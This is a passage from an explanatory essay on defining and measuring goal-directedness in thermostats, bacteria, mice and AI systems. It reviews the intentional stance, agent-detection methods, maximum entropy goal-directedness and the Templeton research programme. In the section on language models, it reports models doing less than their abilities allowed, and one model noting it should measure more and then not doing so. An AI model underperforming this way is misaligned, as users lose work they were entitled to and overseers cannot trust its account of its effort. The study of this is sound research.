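
Combining the two has an odd effect on how the attributed state changes with experience. Suppose a woman must get a message to a man at least once. Her first letter arrives with probability 0.9, and if it does, he moves from house B to house A. She hears nothing and has one more letter to send. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives a high probability that he is at house A, but she should write to house B, because if he is at A, he already has the message.

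She therefore acts as if she had learned that the first letter failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds in general for unlimited agents. A policy that is optimal for one teleo-environment remains optimal later for a version updated on the system's actions and sensor readings and on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. They call this update value-laden filtering.

We could also consistently say that the woman still thinks he is at house A with probability 0.9, but that success can now come only from a letter to house B. The first description changes her belief and the second changes what counts as success, but her behaviour is the same under both. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal policy always has a description of the second kind, with ordinary Bayesian updating. So even a complete record of what a system would do does not determine which part of its state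 is belief and which part is desire.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves a version of the triviality argument as a theorem. A policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the paper constructs an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to "doom", a condition from which success never comes. Conversely, a policy that acts at random is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well, and the random policy cannot be the only optimal one.

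A rock is deterministic because it responds to every input in the same way, so its behaviour counts as optimal for some goal. An observer therefore cannot tell agents from other things by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

Limits on a system's abilities change this result. For example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time and is the only optimal rule without memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help show which attributions are natural, but they have only begun to study them. They also say their theory leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

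### Real patterns

In his 1991 article *Real Patterns*, Dennett asked whether beliefs and goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. He argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

His main example was John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders are not part of the rule, just as goals are not part of the laws of physics, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict which cells will be on much later without working out every step.

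The same reasoning applies to a homing torpedo. Recording whether it turns left or right each second for ten minutes takes 600 bits. If the rule "it turns towards the loudest noise" is right 95% of the time, someone who knows where the noise was can reconstruct the record from the rule plus about 172 bits to correct the exceptions. The twitching creature's utility function saves nothing because it has to list every twitch, just as McGregor and colleagues' environment of doom has to contain the whole policy. Comparing description lengths seems to be the best answer to the triviality argument, since it explains why some goals are empty and still allows others to be informative.

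In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human affairs from the motions of particles alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss that many different movements of fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order. That fact resembles plasticity. It does not depend on the Martians' interests, and an experimenter can test it.

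However, a short description is not enough to establish a goal. The law of gravity and the principle of least action both describe a falling rock briefly. The intentional description has to do better than the physical one an observer could otherwise use, and this comparison depends on how much the observer can calculate and whether they record rudder movements or molecules. Dennett accepted some of this dependence on the observer. He allowed that two observers might find different patterns of belief in one person and make different mistakes in prediction, with no further fact to decide between them. Like coarse-grained entropy, his patterns are objective once someone has chosen the variables, but they give no basis for calling the faulty thermostat's 25 °C wrong.

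## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Dennett's idea that an intentional description should predict better than a physical one includes no way to measure the improvement. AI researchers have since proposed several ways to calculate it. Some need only a record of a system's behaviour, while others require an experimenter to change the system's surroundings.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description lists the output for each input. An agent description specifies a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would serve it.

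Let *M*_d be the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the devices the observer considers possible, and let *M*_g be the same for agents. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(agent) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle chooses its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. Under the agent description, it takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The table gives −ln *M* for each description, and a lower number means a better prediction.

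| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

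For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The inefficient path also counts as an agent's, because simple reactions would be unlikely to lead to that balloon at all. The fifth path counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, worse than the device description.

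A weakness of the method is that it allows only two possibilities. It gives the triangle with the random path a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description predicts that path well. The triangle that turns at walls might also have counted as an agent if "avoid walls" had been one of the possible goals.

Orseau and colleagues also considered a much more general version, in which the devices are all possible computer programs and shorter programs have a higher prior probability. One of these programs could contain a planner that works out how to reach any given goal. Describing an agent as a device then never requires a description longer than the agent description plus this planner. The advantage of calling something an agent therefore has a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

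One remedy is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. But the penalty does not include the planning time in the agent description, so almost anything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the prior probability of agents to compensate. They accept that the result therefore depends on how heavily the observer penalises computation, and they call the probability subjective for this reason.

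### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents in a causal model requires intervention (*Discovering Agents*, 2022). They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and stresses that it concerns how a system functions, not whether it has experiences.

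For example, a mouse might learn that the left tunnel leads to cheese. An experimenter then swaps the far ends of the tunnels and lets the mouse discover the change. If the mouse starts to use the right tunnel, its policy depends on what its actions lead to. A stone that rolled down the left tunnel before the swap would still do so afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a whole system by dividing its variables into two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens, such as where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind these events, such as where each tunnel leads and how the mouse chooses. The experimenter holds all variables but two fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other changes too. Repeating this for every pair produces a causal diagram of the system. An arrow from the rule for the tunnels to the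 rule for the mouse's choice suggests that the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the correct diagram if the experimenter can intervene on every variable, including the mechanism variables.

Meeting that condition by trying every combination of 20 two-valued variables would take more than ten million experimental settings. The procedure also needs someone to label the mechanism variables in advance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues left "mechanism" undefined. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent if some variables in the diagram are labelled as mechanisms, but not if all are treated as ordinary variables.

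### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees and does not need these labels. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese and goes there with probability 0.8. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

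A mouse that only ever optimised would always go to the cheese, so it would be a poor model of this one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because this policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its success. In the example, these policies have the form

*P*(towards the cheese) = e^*β* / (e^*β* + e^(−*β*))

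*β* is the rationality parameter. At *β* = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives e^(2*β*) = 4, so the best-fitting value is *β* = ln 2.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

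A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a series of decisions, it adds up the scores for each decision, using the model that best fits the whole series.

They proved three properties of the measure:

- **Invariance:** multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score.
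- **Bounds:** the score is never below zero, and never above the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options in each. A random policy scores zero. A policy that is the only optimal one reaches the upper bound.
- **No score without influence:** if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero.

The first property holds because the calculation adjusts *β* to fit the mouse. An earlier method fixed *β* at 1, so doubling the utility of cheese would make a mouse that always went to the cheese seem more goal-directed, even though its behaviour was the same. The average log probability of its moves would rise from −0.13 to −0.018.

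Because the multiplier may be negative, invariance has the odd consequence that a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but they use the simpler version.

The upper bound grows with the number of decisions. If the mouse makes ten such choices in separate trials, it scores 1.9 nats out of a possible 6.9. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of how much evidence there is for a goal than of how strongly the mouse pursues it.

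An observer who doesn't know the utility function can choose a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score over all utility functions of that variable. This method can favour a means over an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, that variable scores at least as high as the outcome. For example, if plankton reduce their risk from predators only by changing the light level around them, their score for the light level must be at least as high as their score for avoiding predators. This agrees with Wright's view that a constant light level is their goal, but the same ranking would hold for an animal that cared only about the predators.

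### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and three times in ten the wind blows the agent one square towards it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for entering a cliff square and 1 for entering any other square. They calculated one score for this known reward and another for the best utility function they could find using a small neural network.

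The first experiment replaced a proportion of an optimal policy's actions with random ones. At 10% random actions, the scores were 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility. At 40% they were 0.50 and 6.2, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

The second experiment used optimal policies for goals of one to four squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the known reward | Score for the fitted utility |
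|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the known reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. This score rises slightly from three squares to four. The score for the fitted utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's route better than the actual reward does.

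Measured against the known reward, an optimal policy with a one-square goal scores 37.8, but the score falls to 2.4 when one action in ten is random, assuming that the two experiments used the same task. This is probably because, in the model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than mistakes that lose little. An agent that sometimes moves at random makes both equally often, even beside a cliff, and only a low *β* can fit this behaviour. The score therefore depends on which mistakes a system makes as well as how often it makes them.

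The first row also shows that the fitted scores are not exact. The best utility function should predict at least as well as the known reward, but the fitted one scores 34.3 and the known reward scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound.

They list several other limits. An observer needs access to the environment to find out what other policies would have achieved in it. Large problems may require too much computation. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the target is the system's own actions. This is the triviality argument again, and they avoid the problem by choosing targets outside the system's actions.

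The score can also change when the environment does. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have scores that differ by any amount if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the circumstances, but they leave this to later work.

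### Missing cheese, kinds of cheese and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude, partly from variations of the mouse example, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first remove the cheese. No strategy can then obtain any, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

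This objection fails as it stands because systems without influence score zero. If every policy has the same expected utility, the only model left is the completely random one, and every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means that none of them provides evidence of a goal. The same reasoning applies to their example of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes.

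A more serious difficulty is that a hungry mouse may really be searching the empty grid for cheese. It would then score zero for a goal that it seems to have, as would Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. The empty grid can't reveal this goal, but an experimenter could add cheese and see what the mouse does, as Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests.

Their second objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, some protein or relief from hunger. If the mouse only ever meets cheddar, these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. This problem occurred in CliffWorld, where the best-fitting utility function was narrower than the reward for which the policy was optimal.

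Interventions can distinguish between some of these descriptions. If the mouse ignores a peanut and runs to a piece of brie, protein and cheddar become less plausible goals. This resembles Powers's test for the controlled variable and has the same limit, because experimenters can compare only the candidates that someone has thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no list of candidates would be complete. But scientists can rarely rule out every alternative to a hypothesis, and this does not usually make their measurements subjective.

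In the third example, two mice choose at the same moment, and each can see the other's choice. A diagram of how they influence each other contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' definition does not allow. If the mice are competing, each may also have to work out whether the other is bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation soon becomes impractical because it requires so much reasoning.

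Real mice react with a delay, so one could remove the loop by letting each choice depend on what the other mouse did a moment earlier. One could then score the first mouse while treating the second as part of its environment, without finding the best strategy for both. This works only if the second mouse follows a stable policy. The measure can also confuse a mistaken belief with the lack of a goal. The calculation uses what the rival would actually do, so a mouse that responded sensibly to a mistaken belief about its rival would get a low score.

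Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that one can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. A network's activity during a task could still carry information about the goal.

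### Language models: ability and effort

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is not pursuing the goal or because it is not able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities towards a given goal:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*꜀ − *R*₀)

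Here *R* is the model's average performance, *R*₀ is the performance of random choices, and *R*꜀ is the best performance possible with the model's abilities. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, but the model may measure them any number of times. With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the two tallest average 17. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. It has then gained 1.2 centimetres over a random pair out of the 1.8 it could have gained, so its score is about 0.67.

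To estimate *R*꜀, Everitt and colleagues gave each model a separate task in which it only had to find the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and a third was to build the towers as well. During this third task, one in five actions went wrong at random and one in five messages contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined measuring, planning and building. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. They used three, four and five blocks and ran each task 30 times.

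Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short in the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was within the margin of error.

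The models ranked in a similar order across the tasks, and this order did not simply follow their abilities. Two GPT-4 models could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

To check whether longer conversations made the models less accurate, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main explanation.

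The method assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If the model also makes too little effort when measuring a single block, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. A low score could also reflect a conflict with another goal, since developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short. The results therefore show that these models often did less than they could, but not why.

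### Beliefs inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with a search for beliefs inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes, each of which it could see in full. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

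The model also succeeded in every trial in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test that compared its moves only with the stated goal would have counted the moves towards the key as simple errors.

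They then trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The best type of classifier identified about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. It located the goal and the model's own position approximately, but was much less reliable about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

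This addresses the difficulty with the mistaken mouse, but the evidence is incomplete. Some wrong moves would match the reconstructed grid by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (about 83%). Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced a blurred picture to single squares. They also failed to change the model's moves by altering its activity at one layer, so they have not shown that it uses this picture to choose its moves.

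Another recent approach assigns AI systems to levels instead of calculating a score. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based partly on American case law about intent, of whether a system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. At level 0 a system has no representation of a goal and merely reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps to a goal within a single context. A thermostat would be hard to place, because it merely reacts, like a level 0 system, but can't be diverted by argument.

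### Thermostats and bacteria

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, discuss the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature."

Under their formulas, whether a thermostat is more likely to be an agent or a device can depend on which goals the observer considers. Suppose a thermostat receives ten "cold" and ten "warm" readings, and turns the heater on after every cold one and off after every warm one. This record has a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121 under a device description with an unknown probability of heating for each reading, and 1/21 under an agent description with one possible goal and an unknown rate of mistakes. The thermostat is then an agent with probability 0.85. If the observer also considers five other goals equally likely beforehand, such as using as little fuel as possible,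 and they fit the record badly, the record's probability under the agent description drops to about 1/126, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent falls to 0.49. To use this method on real thermostats, observers would first have to agree on a list of devices and goals.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because its policy does not change when its actions have a different effect. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Ashby's homeostat would count as an agent, because its second loop changes its settings when they stop working. A thermostat together with the engineer who maintains it would probably count too.

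MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires a decision, a target variable and a way to try other policies. For a thermostat, these are whether the heater is on, the room's temperature, and a switch that an experimenter can operate by hand. If the thermostat chooses correctly between on and off every ten minutes, it scores 0.69 nats per decision and about 100 nats a day, far more than the mouse. Comparing the two requires dividing each score by its maximum, which gives 1 for the thermostat and 0.28 for the mouse.

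The need to try other policies also helps exclude the room beside the water tank. Nobody can set the flow of heat through its wall independently of the temperatures, so the wall has no alternative policies to test. The wall would still score well against alternatives invented on paper, so the measure excludes passive systems only if the alternatives have to be physically possible.

For a bacterium, the decision could be whether to tumble in the next tenth of a second, and the target could be the nutrient concentration a few seconds later. Biologists would need recordings of many cells in a known gradient and a simulation of how cells with other tumbling rules would move. The random baseline is a problem because it has a cell tumbling half the time by default. Suppose a cell tumbles in 10% of these intervals when the concentration is falling and in 7% when it is rising, and spends equal time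 in each. If tumbling helps in the first case as much as it harms in the second, the best-fitting model scores only about 0.0005 nats per decision. Comparing the cell with one that tumbles at the same average rate but ignores the nutrient would give a score about three times as high. Even with the original baseline, about 20 minutes of recording would provide 5 nats of evidence, so the experiment seems feasible.

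An experimenter could apply Kenton and colleagues' test by tracking a cell and controlling the nutrient around it so that running always lowered the concentration and tumbling raised it. An agent would learn to tumble more. A single *E. coli* cell probably would not, because methylation adjusts its sensitivity but does not reverse its response. A population might evolve to do so, as Tagkopoulos's bacteria lost their link between warmth and oxygen. By this test, the lineage would be a better candidate for an agent than the cell, whereas biologists usually hold the opposite view.

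Biologists have measured something close to Everitt and colleagues' ratio in bacteria. A cell that tumbles regardless of the nutrient makes no progress up a gradient on average, so the baseline is zero. If the rate at which *E. coli* acquires information represents its ability, it scores above 0.5 for climbing the gradient in Mattingly and colleagues' measurements. But the researchers chose climbing as the goal, and the ratio would not show whether the cell was pursuing something else.

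## What would a tractable research programme require?

Researchers can calculate how goal-directed a mouse or a thermostat is once they have chosen a boundary, a goal and a set of alternatives. A research programme would need a way of making those choices that other laboratories could repeat. It would also need some reason to expect that thermostats, bacteria and embryos have enough in common to be worth studying together, and not everyone thinks they do.

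### Is there a domain to study?

The main argument for treating goal-directed systems as a single domain is that some laws hold whatever a system is made of. Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit is the same for a magnetic disk as for a molecule, and Touchette and Lloyd's limit on how much a measurement can contribute to control applies to both a switch and a heated room. McShea (2012) goes further in *Upper-directed systems*, arguing that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes, embryos, people with plans and evolution itself share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it.

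The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the main argument against reducing every science's laws to laws of physics in *Special Sciences* (1974). His example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, shell beads or signatures on cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common, so no law of physics corresponds to Gresham's. Fodor concluded that a science can have laws about things it groups by function even if no physical law corresponds to that grouping.

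"Goal-directed system" may be a grouping of this kind. McShea and Babcock's examples of directing fields include the sound around a ship and the gradients of messenger RNA that divide a fruit fly embryo into segments. Their largest example is the Milky Way, which a dung beetle uses to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile. Each field is bigger than what it guides, but physicists have no reason to expect sound, RNA and starlight to obey one equation. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose agency and field theory*, which summarises a grant to develop the theory, acknowledges that researchers still have to work out what counts as a directing field.

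Systems made of different materials can still obey the same physical law. As a liquid and its vapour approach their critical temperature *T*꜀, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as (*T*꜀ − *T*)^0.33, and the magnetisation of some magnets shrinks in the same way near their own critical temperature. In 2000 the philosopher Robert Batterman used such cases to explain how very different materials can behave alike. Physicists can show why the differences between a fluid and a magnet stop affecting this behaviour near the critical point.

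Nobody has a comparable explanation for goal-directed systems, and the laws these systems share are too general to distinguish them from other systems. The minimum heat of convergence also applies to a pendulum, and the limit on measurement applies to any feedback loop, whatever it keeps constant. Physicists can therefore meet the conditions about measurable quantities and shared regularities, out of the four conditions for a domain, but only for feedback in general. They lack a criterion for identifying goal-directed systems within that broader class.

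### Agency and the arrow of time

People act to affect the future and not the past, although the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. FQxI's *Agency in time-reversal symmetric microphysics*, the summary of a project led by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, proposes to study how this asymmetry relates to the second law of thermodynamics.

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), Rovelli considers an observer who tracks only a few large-scale variables. These variables usually seem to determine their own future, but agency appears where the same large-scale past can lead to different large-scale futures, depending on details the observer does not track. For example, a walker at a fork might go either way, and her footprints then record which way she went. Rovelli traces this new information to the growth of entropy, which also explains why there are footprints of past walks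 but not of future ones.

If he is right, there could be no agency at thermal equilibrium, and none in a complete microscopic description. That doesn't rule agency out of physics, since heat also disappears from such a description. But a tossed coin also turns microscopic details into a large-scale record, so the arrow of time is a necessary condition for agency but doesn't distinguish the walker from the coin.

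### The Templeton call

The John Templeton Foundation's *Science of Purpose Funding Initiative* allocated more than $20 million over five years to nine strands of research, with final decisions on proposals due in June 2021. One strand was about what goal-directed systems have in common. In its call for proposals, the foundation asked whether a single model could explain some or all of its seven categories, from embryos to hurricanes, whether a general theory is possible, and whether goal-directedness works differently at different scales of time and size. It was equally willing to fund a demonstration that no general theory is possible.

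Another question was whether some test could separate reflexes from the pursuit of goals, and rigid programmes from motivation. A moth circling a light follows fixed rules, whereas a cat that wants to catch a mouse can choose her tactics. The foundation's example of a reflex, the knee jerk, shows how much such a test depends on which variable is treated as the target. When a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon, it slightly stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts. In a standing person, this contraction would help keep the knee from buckling. If the target is the muscle's length, the reflex is a negative feedback loop and the hammer gives it a misleading input, like a warm hand on a thermostat's sensor, but if the target is the foot's position, the kick achieves nothing.

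The call also distinguishes two modes of goal-directedness. In the controlled mode, one entity pursues an end and settles down when it gets there, as when a sleeping dog shifts to stay in a patch of sun. In the exploratory mode, as in immune systems, many entities try different things and most fail, but the population succeeds because the successful ones multiply. If one immune cell in 100,000 can bind a new virus, researchers who measure the success of a randomly chosen cell will almost always find failure, but they may find success within weeks if they apply the same measure to the whole population. They would have to decide which mode they are measuring.

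Applicants had to explain what they meant by "goal directed", preferably in a way that someone could apply in practice. But the foundation did not want work debating the term's definition, or research on how goal-directed systems arise. In a parallel strand on agency and evolution, the John Templeton Foundation also excluded work on definitions but accepted questions about origins.

### What the funded projects reported

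There seems to be no public list of the grants made under the commonalities strand, but several related projects have reported results. Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* describes a project the initiative funded from 2020 to 2023. Its researchers simulated networks of chemical reactions and found that self-maintaining networks appear spontaneously once the reactions are numerous and complex enough. They were still looking for the exact size and complexity required. They count every such network as directed at its own maintenance from the moment it exists, so the simulations show how goals begin only if one accepts that definition.

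The John Templeton Foundation also supported Virgo and Biehl. The aim of its *Bayesian agents in a physical world* is to map which physical systems an observer can consistently interpret as agents. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo showed that one can in principle check whether a given system fits their definition of solving a given decision problem. This makes a particular attribution testable, but someone still has to propose the decision problem.

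The University of Minnesota received the largest grant, which its *Research on Purpose* puts at nearly $15 million. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Agency, Directionality, and Function*, the project's seven clusters of research groups were to clarify concepts, build formal models of agency, make goal-directedness measurable, and test ways to detect and manipulate directionality in living systems. The university's *Announcing the Consortium for Advancing a Science of Purpose* describes an $8 million successor that runs from April 2026 to March 2031. It credits the earlier project with new ways of organising collaboration between disciplines, but does not mention an agreed measure of goal-directedness. None of these projects appears to have produced a general theory, or a proof that there cannot be one.

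### Was it right to exclude definitions?

Scientists can often make progress before they agree on a definition. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers, marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, differed by several degrees in between. But they put objects in the same order from cold to hot, and physicists used them for generations before 1848, when Kelvin proposed a scale that does not depend on any particular liquid. The foundation could reasonably hope for similar progress on goal-directedness, especially as philosophers had been arguing over how to define it since the 1940s.

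The exclusion works well for questions about mechanism, since someone studying how a torpedo corrects its course does not need to know whether hurricanes have goals. But it causes problems when researchers ask what all goal-directed systems have in common, because the answer depends on which systems count. Heylighen's definition includes hurricanes, while Bich's requirement of regulatory control excludes whirlpools. Two teams using these definitions could reach opposite conclusions about whether storms and bacteria share a structure of goal pursuit, even if they agreed on every observation. A proof that no general theory is possible would also have to specify a fixed class of systems.

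The debate returned anyway. The John Templeton Foundation's *Ideas Challenge Winners* lists two winners on the same theme in a separate competition. Donald Bruckner asks whether self-maintenance is a sophisticated form of goal-directedness or something else, and Justin Garson proposes that goals are simply intentions, meaning inner representations that guide action. Garson's view would exclude most of the foundation's seven categories. McShea and Babcock, working under another of the foundation's grants, reported "a widespread lack of clarity" about teleology. A better rule might have been to accept any clear definition but require applicants to show whether their results hold under a rival one.

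Excluding questions about a system's origin does less harm, because a cell that formed by chance would climb a gradient in the same way as an identical cell with an ordinary origin. But organisational theories hold that a system has goals because it produces its own parts, so a programme that excludes origins must still allow researchers to study how the system keeps producing them.

### Why researchers have to restrict the choices

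Even a small system offers far too many choices. Take 20 variables that can each be on or off. The number of ways to divide them into two groups, with at least one variable in each, is

2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287

A computer could examine all of these divisions, but the results would be hard to trust. A test that wrongly finds an agent in 5% of the divisions without one would produce about 26,000 false positives in a system that contains no agent.

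The goals are a much greater problem. The variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, and any set of states could be the target, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible target sets, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Data do not help much, because a system recorded for 10,000 steps visits at most 10,000 states, and it has succeeded at every target set that includes all the states it visited. There are at least 2^1,038,576 such sets.

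Modest restrictions make the problem manageable. Suppose 20 binary variables lie in a row and must be split into two unbroken stretches, one of which is the agent. With 19 places to cut and two choices of agent, there are 38 splits. If a target can fix the values of only one or two variables, there are 40 + 760 = 800 targets. That gives 38 × 800 = 30,400 combinations, which a laptop could check. But a restriction can also exclude the right answer, for instance if the system's goal involves three variables at once.

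Virgo and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the observer's role, and also mention a biological alternative, which is to favour the goal of continuing to exist. One of the two ways is to study every boundary, every goal and every way of achieving it together, using mathematics that applies to all of them without listing them. The two-state thermostat, in its room at 19, 20 or 21 °C, is small enough to show how this could work. The thermostat and its room have six joint states, and so 64 possible target sets. From any starting state, they end up alternating between (on, 19 °C) and (off, 20 °C). This fact is enough to show that the thermostat is a good regulator for the 16 targets that contain both states and for none of the other 48.

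This gives a complete map of possible goals but no reason to prefer one to another. With its wires crossed, the thermostat gets stuck at either (on, 21 °C) or (off, 19 °C), and it counts as a good regulator for every target that contains at least one of these states. There are 48 such targets, three times as many as for the working thermostat. If nothing in the room ever changed, all 63 non-empty targets would count.

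The other way is to score each choice and keep the one with the highest score. A simple score, in bits, is log₂ of the number of starting points that lead to a target divided by the number of states in the target. The working thermostat brings all six starting points to two states, which gives log₂(6/2) = 1.58 bits. The miswired one brings four starting points to the single state (on, 21 °C), which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the thermostat that overheats the room scores higher. This score measures convergence, which a marble in a bowl also shows. A score can replace an observer's choice only if there is a good reason to choose that score.

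### Seven requirements

The following list is a synthesis, and none of the works it draws on proposes it as a whole.

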